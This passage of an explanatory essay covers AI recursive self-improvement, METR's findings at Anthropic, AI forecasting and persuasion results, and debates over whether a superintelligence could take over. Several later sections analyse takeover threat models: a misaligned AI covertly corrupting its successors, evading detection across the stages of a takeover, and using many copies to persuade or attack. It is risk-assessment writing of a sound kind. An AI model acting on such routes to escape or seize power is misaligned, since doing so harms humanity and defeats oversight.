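Anthropic's figures show a similar division of labour. Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of the company's research and development tasks, but Naam found no tasks on the company's graph that Claude completed entirely on its own. People still had to choose the direction and step in when the work went wrong.

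AI models' research judgement is improving, though. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers, and Mythos Preview's were better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave AI agents an open AI safety problem, broadly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had made modest progress in about a week. The agents came close to solving it after more than 800 hours of combined work, although people had set the problem.

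A shortage of data could also slow AI's self-improvement. Companies can generate endless practice material in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes an optimistic scenario in which AI first uses such material to learn to automate AI research, then discovers how to learn other skills from very few human examples. The second step probably requires a learning method that nobody has found yet. Without it, AI would still need human examples or slow real-world practice to learn work that a computer can't check.

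AI progress could therefore speed up in some areas and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term, with rapid gains in software, mathematics and games, and slow gains in messier work. They also expect short periods of faster growth. For example, suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI learns to do one of them with almost none. Overall efficiency doubles, then stops improving until AI can speed up the other process too.

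The essay *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that as developers add agents and chips, friction will keep increasing and more of the work will be repetition. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues more generally that every feedback loop eventually reaches a limit. Smartphone sales and capabilities, for example, grew explosively from 2010 until about 2015, when the market became saturated. But the limit for AI could be too high to protect anyone, as with Yudkowsky's supernova.

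A shortage of chips might also ease. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that if better software can't sustain an explosion, AI could also design better chips and help to manufacture more of them. It argues that progress would very likely accelerate eventually once all three loops (software, chip design and chip production) were running. Cunningham and colleagues add a revenue loop, in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more hardware. The hardware and revenue loops are slower than the software loop because factories and power stations take years to build. They can also meet political resistance, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

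### Do a million AI researchers make faster discoveries?

In the simple model, better software increases research effort by letting the same chips run more AI researchers. The outcome therefore depends heavily on λ, and on how much a very large number of AI agents can achieve together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described this prospect as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

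The experiments Naam reviewed suggest that adding more agents may not be enough to make AI improve itself ever faster. Extra agents helped more with speed than with hard problems, and in some experiments the gains on hard problems may have stopped altogether. Naam thinks agents working in parallel can help automate searches for better settings in an AI system, but he is much less hopeful that they will produce the new concepts he expects a self-sustaining loop to need.

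If he is right, the explosion doesn't happen even with full automation. Suppose progress depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers instead of on R^λ. With R proportional to A, the growth rate is then proportional to log(A) × A^(−β). The logarithm rises so slowly that this product eventually falls for any β above zero, so however slowly ideas get harder to find, adding more copies of the same AI can't sustain the growth rate.

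OpenAI's recent work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, looks like evidence against diminishing returns. The company announced that about 10,000 agents, working together for 88 hours, had solved a problem about the equations that had stumped mathematicians for generations. Naam replies that the number of agents doesn't show how much each extra agent contributed. Finding that out would require giving the same problem to 100 or 1,000 agents and comparing the results.

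Naam's evidence covers teams of up to about 100 agents, but he extends the curves to a billion, a range over which small errors become enormous. The experiments also set many agents to work on the same problem, whereas a research lab has thousands of problems to divide among them. If AI progress comes mostly from many small, fairly independent improvements, extra agents could help far more than his curves suggest. His pessimism is better founded if progress depends on a few difficult ideas.

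### What METR found at Anthropic

In November 2026, after Naam had made his case, outside researchers published their first detailed look at the self-improvement loop inside a leading company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI.

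This counts against the more pessimistic readings of OpenAI's figures. If AI has helped Anthropic make two years of progress in one, it must contribute much more than a count of experiments would suggest. This also supports Cunningham and colleagues' view that the loop is getting stronger.

But faster progress counts as self-sustaining acceleration only if it continues without more people or chips, and Anthropic had more of both. Sceptics included David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, the sceptics objected that the public evidence was not rigorous, or that the gains seemed to come from spending on computing power, which was growing even faster than capability. METR's finding about training compute only partly answers the second objection, because companies also use chips to run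 experiments and AI assistants. At OpenAI, the share of research computing power used to run AI coding tools grew a hundredfold in six months.

The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). According to Infobae, METR's researchers warned that the index favours easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive.

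Staff surveys suggest larger gains. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Cunningham and colleagues' measure, a real doubling of research productivity would put the loop above the threshold if the newer model scored less than five points higher than Mythos 5, because five successive gains of 15 per cent make a doubling. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little thought, and employees each feeling 12 times faster doesn't mean the company is 12 times faster. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a small and loosely worded staff survey. METR also warned in that review that AI could speed up research substantially well before it automated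 all of it.

METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its researchers had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed their minds about bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Outsiders can't check their reasoning because Anthropic cut material from the public report. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the material was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

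Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger, wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. He accepted that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could intervene. Even with full automation, whether progress took off would depend on the balance between λ and β. McCandlish's summary of METR's findings was more restrained. He said that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, but that the pace of development could increase further.

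### Dangerous capability without an explosion

Even if the loop never sustains itself, AI may become far more capable than people. In the last row of the table, each doubling of software efficiency takes longer than the one before, but software still becomes a thousand times as efficient in 15 years. That row assumes no new chips, though developers are buying more every year. Naam himself expects extremely rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. He says AI is already superhuman at some games and is becoming superhuman in the most formal parts of mathematics. Noah Smith, who published Naam's article, is undecided about whether an intelligence explosion will happen but doubts that it matters much in practice. He expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way.

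The argument for catastrophe requires AI far more capable than people, but step 1 doesn't require it by any particular date. Slower progress mainly affects step 5, whether people notice and correct problems in time. Ord fears that an explosion would speed up AI's capabilities relative to safety research and society's ability to respond. Each new model could be so far ahead of the last that people would never learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems, and a company a few months ahead of its rivals might gain a decisive lead. All three dangers are smaller without an explosion.

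Ord describes another danger that depends less on how fast AI improves. A misaligned AI that helps build its successors could deliberately corrupt them so that every later system inherits its goals. To do this without being caught, it would need a large enough role in the work, and AI can gain that role even if each generation takes longer to build than the last.

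## Where does being smarter than people stop helping?

Step 4 of the argument for catastrophe assumes that a highly capable AI could turn its intelligence into power over events. How well it could do this depends on what else each task requires. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) explains this with an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and extra intelligence may help just as little when something else is scarce.

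Amodei imagines a data centre running millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He doubts that these copies would transform the world within days, but he also doubts that they would add very little. He guesses that five things would hold them back:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals take time to respond to an experiment, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished.
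- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials, and they are slow to change their habits.
- Physical laws set absolute limits. Nothing can travel faster than light, for example.

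Amodei expects intelligent AI to get around most of these limits over time, though never completely. An AI might replace a slow experiment on live animals with a quick one on cells, or help physicists build a bigger accelerator. It can't break physical laws, but people are usually far from the limits those laws set.

How much the constraints that people impose limit an AI depends on whether it is aligned. Amodei assumes that an aligned AI would not break laws or harm people to get results faster. A misaligned AI might be willing to do both, so rules would constrain it only where people could enforce them.

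### Slow experiments and missing data

Mukunda (2026) argues in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that intelligence helps most where feedback is fast and clear. In coding and mathematics, an AI can catch a mistake before it leads to others, but in cancer research it may have to wait years to see how patients respond to a treatment. Mukunda expects people to use AI first where feedback is best, which would leave the problems where intelligence helps less.

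Mukunda's historical example is the race to build an aeroplane in 1903. Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. But his small models were a poor guide to how a full-sized plane would fly, and his plane fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and they built a plane that the pilot had to keep correcting, as a cyclist does. This supports Mukunda's claim that feedback can matter more than resources. But the wind tunnel also gave the Wrights feedback faster, so clever people can sometimes find ways to speed up feedback themselves.

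Mukunda also draws on the Manhattan Project, which cost almost $2 billion. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4 per cent of the cost. The plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 per cent. If superhuman physicists had done all the work at Los Alamos instantly and for free, and nothing else had changed, the project would have cost 4 per cent less. But better physicists might also have found a cheaper way to make uranium and plutonium, so they could have saved more than 4 per cent.

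Mukunda accepts that intelligence might improve the hit rate in cancer research, though it could not make patients respond faster. A higher hit rate could save a lot of time. Suppose each trial takes five years, researchers run one trial at a time, and one candidate drug in ten works. On average, they will need 50 years to find a drug that works. If better judgement raised the success rate to one in two, they would need an average of ten years. Even if they picked a working drug first, they would still need five years to test it.

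Amodei thinks more intelligence could still speed up biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in the field. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The delay was due more to lacking the idea than to lacking data. Amodei guesses that such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. His examples show that cleverer researchers could have made some discoveries sooner, but they don't show how many such discoveries remain.

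The shortage of practice material outside mathematics and coding could be harder to solve. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, points out that for most work the internet contains only descriptions and advice. He compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A more efficient learner would need fewer examples, but that doesn't help if there are none.

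Reed doubts that AI companies can fill the gap with simulations. An AI that doesn't yet understand a task can't tell whether its simulation of the task is accurate. Some of the necessary facts, such as which product customers will prefer, don't exist until people choose. Reed concludes that AI will become superhuman in most fields only by working in them. He considers this good news, because AI would gain its abilities slowly in the economy instead of suddenly inside a data centre.

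People learn new jobs by doing them, and an AI might do the same. Reed replies that developers would need a wide range of real problems to find out which methods of learning on the job work best. Even if he is right, the shortage of such problems is temporary. Companies are already using AI across the economy, and each new use can provide more of them. Reed himself thinks the world will almost certainly look nothing like normal in 50 years.

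### Chaos and irreducible error

Better data can reduce many errors, but tiny errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so even a huge improvement in measurement lets us predict only a little further ahead. Amodei's example is the three-body problem, the motion of three objects under one another's gravity. He thinks even an extremely powerful AI could generally predict such a system only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.

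The arithmetic shows why. Suppose errors double every two days. An initial error E₀ grows to E₀ × 2^(t/2) after t days. If a forecast is useful until the error reaches some level L, it lasts for

T = 2 × log₂(L/E₀) days.

Measurements that are 1,000 times more precise make E₀ 1,000 times smaller, which adds 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20, days to the forecast. Measurements a million times more precise add about 40 days. Adding a whole year would require measurements about 10^55 times more precise. Greater precision has logarithmic returns, and no amount of intelligence changes the rate at which the errors grow. Weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

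Chaos is much less of an obstacle to someone who can act on a system as well as observe it. Nobody can predict exactly where a riderless bicycle will fall, but a child can keep one upright by correcting each wobble while it is small. If errors double every two days, they grow by only about 41 per cent in one day, so an AI that could measure and correct them daily would not have to predict months ahead. But it would need a way to make the corrections, and nobody has one for the weather.

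Chaos is one source of irreducible error, the part of a prediction error that no reasoner can remove. Forecasters often measure their errors with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that on the best information anyone could gather, an event has probability p. A forecaster who gives it probability q can expect a score of

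p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second comes from the forecaster's mistake. If the true probability is 70 per cent, a forecaster who says 60 per cent can expect a score of 0.22. A perfect forecaster can expect 0.21, which is only slightly better because most of the error is irreducible.

In practice nobody knows p. If even the best human forecasters make large errors, we can't tell from their scores alone whether the world is unpredictable or people are not very good at predicting it.

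### Are people already near the limit?

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think people are near the limit of possible performance at some of the tasks where others most fear superhuman AI. They expect AI to keep getting more capable, but doubt it will far surpass people who use AI.

Machines easily beat people at chess because people calculate slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that speed matters in few real-world tasks. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest. In many other tasks, they think, people already perform close to the best possible level, and most of the remaining error can't be eliminated.

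They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They expect this to be true "particularly" of teams of humans, "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They admit that the predictions need careful wording and are unsure, for example, how much to allow for well-known human weaknesses such as overconfidence in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion.

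In May 2026, on a blog also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan defended their wider view with two other arguments, neither of which requires people to be near a limit. The first was that AI will change employment slowly because companies have to build products and reorganise their work. The second was that society can limit misuse by strengthening its defences, although they acknowledged that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. In another post that month, they and three colleagues accepted that there was growing evidence that AI agents could work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

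### The forecasting contests

AI forecasters improved quickly in 2026. In February, professional forecasters were still ahead of AI on the forecasting website Metaculus, which projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027 (Metaculus 2026). In May, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, AI was approaching the accuracy of the site's combined user forecast but was still far behind the professionals.

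Two months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On questions from prediction markets, which often concern unusual events, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It also cautioned that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

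Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, suspects that the AI systems may be copying the markets. Its *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices when researchers showed it those prices. It also cites a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI did as well as the market but relied heavily on market information. An AI that copies prices would match the people who set them, but that would reveal little about whether AI could do better without seeing the prices.

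On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Among hundreds of entrants, other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. According to Hindustan Times, the questions included what Brent crude oil would cost and whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. Contestants earned the most points by staying closest to the right answer for longest. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had come 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 cup.

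The win doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as worded. The questions ranged well beyond geopolitics, the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the AI did not compete against a trained team with tools. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes such results as more like exhibition matches than strict tests. If people and AI were both near the limit, we would also expect parity on ForecastBench. To clearly contradict the prediction, AI would have to beat strong human teams repeatedly, by a meaningful margin, on geopolitical questions.

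AI may still be worse at conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen if somebody took a particular action and are the most useful kind for making plans. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there think AI has improved but still trails the best superforecasters. They now plan to test it on a copy of the strategy game Civilization, where they can replay a game with one decision changed and see what difference it makes. Forecasts several years ahead are harder to test because researchers would have to wait years for the answers.

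### How much better could a forecaster get?

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, believes there may be little room to forecast better than the best humans. The study found that markets beat simple statistical models by about 3 per cent on sports results and 6 per cent on films' box-office takings. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander replies that sports are a special case, because leagues keep their teams evenly matched to avoid predictable games that people wouldn't watch. On Metaculus, the professionals' Brier score is 0.13 better than that of a naive forecast, compared with a gap of 0.04 in the sports data.

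Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70 per cent, but the gains he expects look modest. On the scale he uses, professional forecasters score about 35, the best human team 40 to 50 and a perfect forecaster 100. He derives limits for AI of 56, 65 and 85 from three rough analogies with earlier advances, one of which is the progress of chess programs since they first beat the human champion. If a market put the chance of an event at 50 per cent and the event then happened, AIs at those limits would on average have estimated 54, 56 and 62 per cent. Alexander calculated parts of the scale roughly and chose the analogies himself, so these figures mostly illustrate what a moderate improvement would look like.

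An AI could be near the limit on every question and still gain a lot by using a small edge on thousands of them. A gambler who stakes 8 per cent of their money on each of 1,000 even-money bets, and wins 54 per cent of them, ends up with about 25 times what they started with. Real markets would probably adjust their prices long before anyone gained that much. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. But this was the sixth-best return in the market's history, and luck may explain much of any result that extreme.

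### AI against debate champions and canvassers

The evidence on persuasion is harder to reconcile with the idea that experts are near the limit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments totaling 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to change their mind, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

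The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points. The AI moved it by 4.6 points more, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1. It beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points and the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament by 5.6.

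In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their earlier conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The researchers then made a version of the AI write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, who had averaged 54 words and 95 seconds per reply. The unrestricted AI had averaged 294 words and started replying almost immediately. The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

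Professional canvassers took part in the other two experiments. In one, the AI and canvassers from a British fundraising company asked people to donate real money to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI was more than three times as effective.

None of this contradicts the prediction as worded, which covers only persuading people to act against their own interest. People give up nothing by changing an opinion about policy, and although donating costs them money, they often do it willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity. A direct test would have to persuade people to do something that clearly harmed them, which researchers could hardly do ethically.

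But the results do weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. If elite debaters had been close to the limit of persuasion, the AI could not have moved opinion over 50% further than they did. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the AI won only through speed, since it tied when slowed down, but they would then concede that speed matters outside chess and reactor control. A real campaign would have no reason to slow its AI down. The experiments cover only text, however, so they don't show that AI would beat a skilled person face to face.

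### If raw intelligence does top out

In his July 2026 essay on Noahpinion, Noah Smith takes seriously the idea that people may already be near a limit in some kinds of thinking. His example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman at mathematics but would probably sound like any fairly clever person when discussing where to have lunch. There may be no way to be brilliant at choosing a restaurant. Smith also observes that everyday life has changed little even though AI now beats people at many mental tasks. He still sees three ways AI could transform production.

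The simplest advantage of machine minds is that companies can add more of them by building data centres and robots, while the number of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture land in any city. Naam's evidence that extra agents help little with hard problems matters less here, because much of the economy consists of ordinary tasks that many workers can do at the same time.

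AI might also learn skills that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines that are so smooth that the biggest bump on one enlarged to the size of Germany would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, nobody knows exactly how Zeiss does it, because the knowledge consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees. He suggests that a company refining rare earths, for example, could use smart glasses and sensors to record everything its workers do. An AI could then look for small improvements, test them quickly and keep the ones that worked. This would fit Mukunda's view of where AI is strongest, provided the factory could measure the results quickly, but Smith doesn't report a trial of the idea.

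Third, Smith suggests that some parts of the world follow what he calls "cloud laws", patterns too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but regular enough for an AI to use. His main example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind it and made little progress, but AI models now write fluently even though nobody fully understands how. He wonders whether economies, politics or air turbulence might follow similar laws.

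If geopolitical events follow patterns that people can't see, some of the error that Narayanan and Kapoor consider irreducible is only irreducible for people. Human forecasters could all level off at the same accuracy because they all miss the pattern, while an AI that could see it would keep improving. Language is encouraging evidence that such patterns exist, but people invented language and every speaker learns it, so it was always likely to contain patterns that a mind could pick up. Geopolitics might be more like the weather, which no forecaster can predict far ahead.

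## Would limits on intelligence keep people safe?

Even if AI levels off not far above human intelligence, people might not be safe. The limit would have to be below the level an AI needs to overpower humanity, and nobody knows where that level is.

### Is seizing power too hard for anyone?

Bostrom once imagined an AI that kills everyone for raw material because its only goal is to make paperclips. In February 2023, the political commentator Richard Hanania asked in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* how such a machine would get past the Chinese Communist Party. Hanania, who trained in law and political science, called himself a complete novice on AI and said he had little confidence in his argument.

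Hanania thinks extra intelligence stops helping when a problem is too easy or too hard. Nobody needs to be a genius to understand that 5 × 5 = 25. On a hard question, such as how the United States could bring democracy to China, someone with an IQ of 120 would give a more sensible answer than someone with an IQ of 80, but Hanania isn't sure that an IQ of 160 would add anything. And no amount of intelligence, at least on any familiar scale, would get Xi Jinping to resign and take up American football. Hanania suspects that most problems are too easy or too hard for extra intelligence to help. He thinks people overlook this because they pay most attention to the few feats that only some humans can manage, such as writing a great novel.

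He thinks taking over the world may be one of the problems that are too hard. The AI would start as a program in a Californian company and would have to gain control of the company, then a government, then everyone else. It would also have no good way to practise. A chess program improves by playing against itself, and its practice games are identical to real ones. An AI practising world conquest would need a model of the world and could check that model only by acting in a world it did not yet control.

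Societies are hard to model because their members affect one another. Hanania, following *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, says that complexity grows exponentially with the number of variables. The number of pairs in a group of n people is n(n − 1)/2, which grows more slowly, roughly with the square of n. Three people form 3 pairs and six form 15. The number of possible groups of two or more does grow exponentially, from 4 among three people to 57 among six.

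The AI might outwit whoever stood in its way at each stage, without a master plan. Hanania answers that each stage would be harder than the last, and that the delay would give people time to adjust and other AIs time to appear. He argues that a clever enough AI would foresee these obstacles and settle for making its company more efficient, as its creators intended.

If limits on intelligence deterred an AI from trying to take over, people would get good behaviour without solving alignment. But it would last only while the AI's chances of success stayed poor. The AI would have reason to reconsider if its owners gave it more control.

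### Surviving the failed attempts

The "bullseye framework", another argument from 2023, can hold even if AI takeover is possible. It describes AI development as a race towards two targets. AI hits one when it no longer has goals that would lead it to kill or enslave everyone, and the other when it becomes able to do so. Catastrophe requires an AI that has such goals and is able to act on them.

| | Unwilling to overpower people | Willing to overpower people |
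|---|---|---|
| **Unable** | Flawed tool | Warning shot |
| **Able** | Powerful helper | Catastrophe |

The hope is that people would learn from AIs that try to seize power and fail. After each failure, governments would tighten security, making the next attempt harder, and researchers would get money and evidence, making the next AI more likely to be safe. Suppose only one in a thousand AIs that wanted to take over were able to, and all of them tried openly. People would then see an average of 999 failures before the first success.

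Sceptics who argue this way expect AI takeover attempts to fail because all complex software has bugs. Developers find the bugs that spoil an AI's ordinary work, but nobody tests its ability to take over the world, so bugs that affect only a takeover could remain. AIs with different goals would also be rivals, so a weak one might strike too early to avoid being overtaken by a stronger one.

Conquering the planet would take some of the same skills as running a multinational company, including planning, persuasion, computer security and managing large organisations. Developers will test and improve those skills because customers will pay for them. The most dangerous AIs would also give the fewest warnings, since an AI that could judge its own chances would not attack while it expected to lose.

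A more capable AI built after an earlier one fails would face a better-prepared world. Critics overlook this when they argue that each failure only postpones the end because somebody will build a more capable AI later. The outcome depends on whether defences improve faster than AI does, and on whether people act on the warnings they get. The milder incidents with AI agents in 2026 are early evidence about that.

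### A small lead can be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares think a ceiling on intelligence would provide little safety. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the laws of physics allow minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, never sleep, and can copy themselves and trade experiences. They reason that today's transistors switch so much faster than neurons fire that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person even if it needed a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one firing. They offer this as an illustration of what is physically possible, not as a forecast, and it concerns only speed, which doesn't guarantee correct thinking.

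They also object to judging superintelligence by the differences between clever and ordinary people, as Hanania does with IQ scores. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, from the same supplement, defines intelligence as what separates humans from mice, not nerds from jocks. Nearly everything humans do would be as far beyond a mouse as getting Xi to play football is beyond Hanania. But this comparison helps their case only if AI can get that far ahead of people, which a low ceiling on intelligence would prevent.

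Yudkowsky and Soares's other point holds even if intelligence has a low limit. In a conflict, an AI would only have to solve problems better than its opponents, not perfectly. They give the example of the Spanish conquistadors, who overcame other societies without having better brains. But much of the conquistadors' success was due to smallpox, so the example is weaker evidence for the value of superior planning than it might seem.

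How much a small advantage matters depends on the kind of conflict. In a long war, small advantages add up. A side with a 55 per cent chance of winning each of 1,001 independent and equally important battles has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of winning most of them. In a secret takeover, a single detection can end the attempt. An AI that must get through 20 stages undetected will succeed about 12 per cent of the time if its chance at each stage is 90 per cent, and about 82 per cent of the time if its chance at each is 99 per cent. The AI therefore needs to be close to perfect, and a limit on how well anyone can predict people's reactions might prevent that.

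The best answer to the argument from relative advantage is that people would have AI of their own. A rogue AI facing a thousand equally capable AIs working for people would probably lose, however clever they all were. A ceiling on intelligence would help, because if every developer's AI approached the same limit, the leader would find it harder to stay ahead, and nobody would have an AI that could beat all the others.

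But this defence works only if someone has aligned most of the other AIs. If developers train their models in similar ways, many models may share the same fault. A ceiling on intelligence would then keep the AIs roughly equal in ability, but people would have none they could rely on for protection.

### Speed and copies

Many readers objected to Hanania's essay, and he answered them in a second post. Some said that an AI could make up for limited intelligence by thinking very fast. One asked whether Hanania could take over the Chinese Communist Party in a year if he experienced a million years in that time and never got tired or changed his goals. Hanania admitted that he didn't know how to think about this.

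He quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker's reply in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Pinker pointed out that Einstein was no genius at world affairs, so an Einstein who thought a thousand times faster might only produce bad plans for world government more quickly. Speed also helps little when the number of possibilities grows exponentially. For example, if each extra element in a scientific theory doubles the number of theories to check, someone who searches a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more elements. Pinker concluded that scientists depend on searching in the right places, and that they learn where to look from experiments, which take time.

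*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, accepts part of this. They compare research to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, which makes it only 2.5 times as fast overall. In general, if thinking takes up a share s of a project and becomes k times faster, the whole project becomes

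1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. If thinking takes up 90 per cent of the work, even a 10,000-fold increase in speed makes the project only about ten times faster.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this formula understates what fast thinkers could do, because they could also reduce the time spent on everything else. They could get more out of old data, replace one slow test with many quick and less reliable ones, or build a device that works whichever theory is true. The Human Genome Project, planned to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods. This shows that clever people can remove bottlenecks, but the project still took 13 years, with thinking and laboratory work going on together throughout.

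They also cite Einstein's theory of general relativity, which astronomers tested during the solar eclipse of 1919. Careful thinkers already had good reason to believe the theory, because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not. Einstein needed very little data, but no amount of thought could have replaced the observations of Mercury that astronomers had already made.

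Hanania called Pinker's reply a better version of his own argument. He thought that if Pinker was right, a superintelligence might still destroy humanity, but it would first need something like research institutions, which would give people time to work on alignment. People could also look for those institutions, which would be harder to hide than an AI's reasoning.

The number of copies of an AI could matter more than its speed. Naam's evidence suggests that extra agents help little with a single hard problem, but a takeover might consist largely of ordinary tasks that many agents could do at once, such as writing to people, earning money and looking for weaknesses in computer systems. One of Hanania's readers mentioned persuading ten thousand people at the same time, which no human can do and nobody has learned to resist. In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI needed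 no unusual insight to beat debate champions, and it lost its lead when the researchers slowed it down.

Many copies could also make many attempts. An AI with a 12 per cent chance of success would have about a 72 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Real attempts would not be independent, because people would learn from the first failure. The copies would share weaknesses too, so if one misjudged a security system, the others probably would as well. While people controlled the data centres the copies ran on, they could limit the number of copies or switch them all off, provided they knew something was wrong.

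### Destroying takes less skill than ruling

Hanania thought the most important objection was that killing people is easier than controlling them. He had imagined an AI working its way up through politics, but several readers pointed out that it could kill everyone, or threaten to, without understanding society in detail. A president who orders a nuclear strike doesn't need a model of the millions of people it will kill. Another reader observed that someone can drive from Los Angeles to New York by watching the nearby traffic and correcting course, without predicting what every other driver will do. Hanania conceded the point, writing that he had found complexity theory a useful way to think about alignment, but "that seems wrong now".

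The objection also makes irreducible error less reassuring. An AI that can't predict an election can still do things whose results are easy to predict, and destructive actions are often of this kind.

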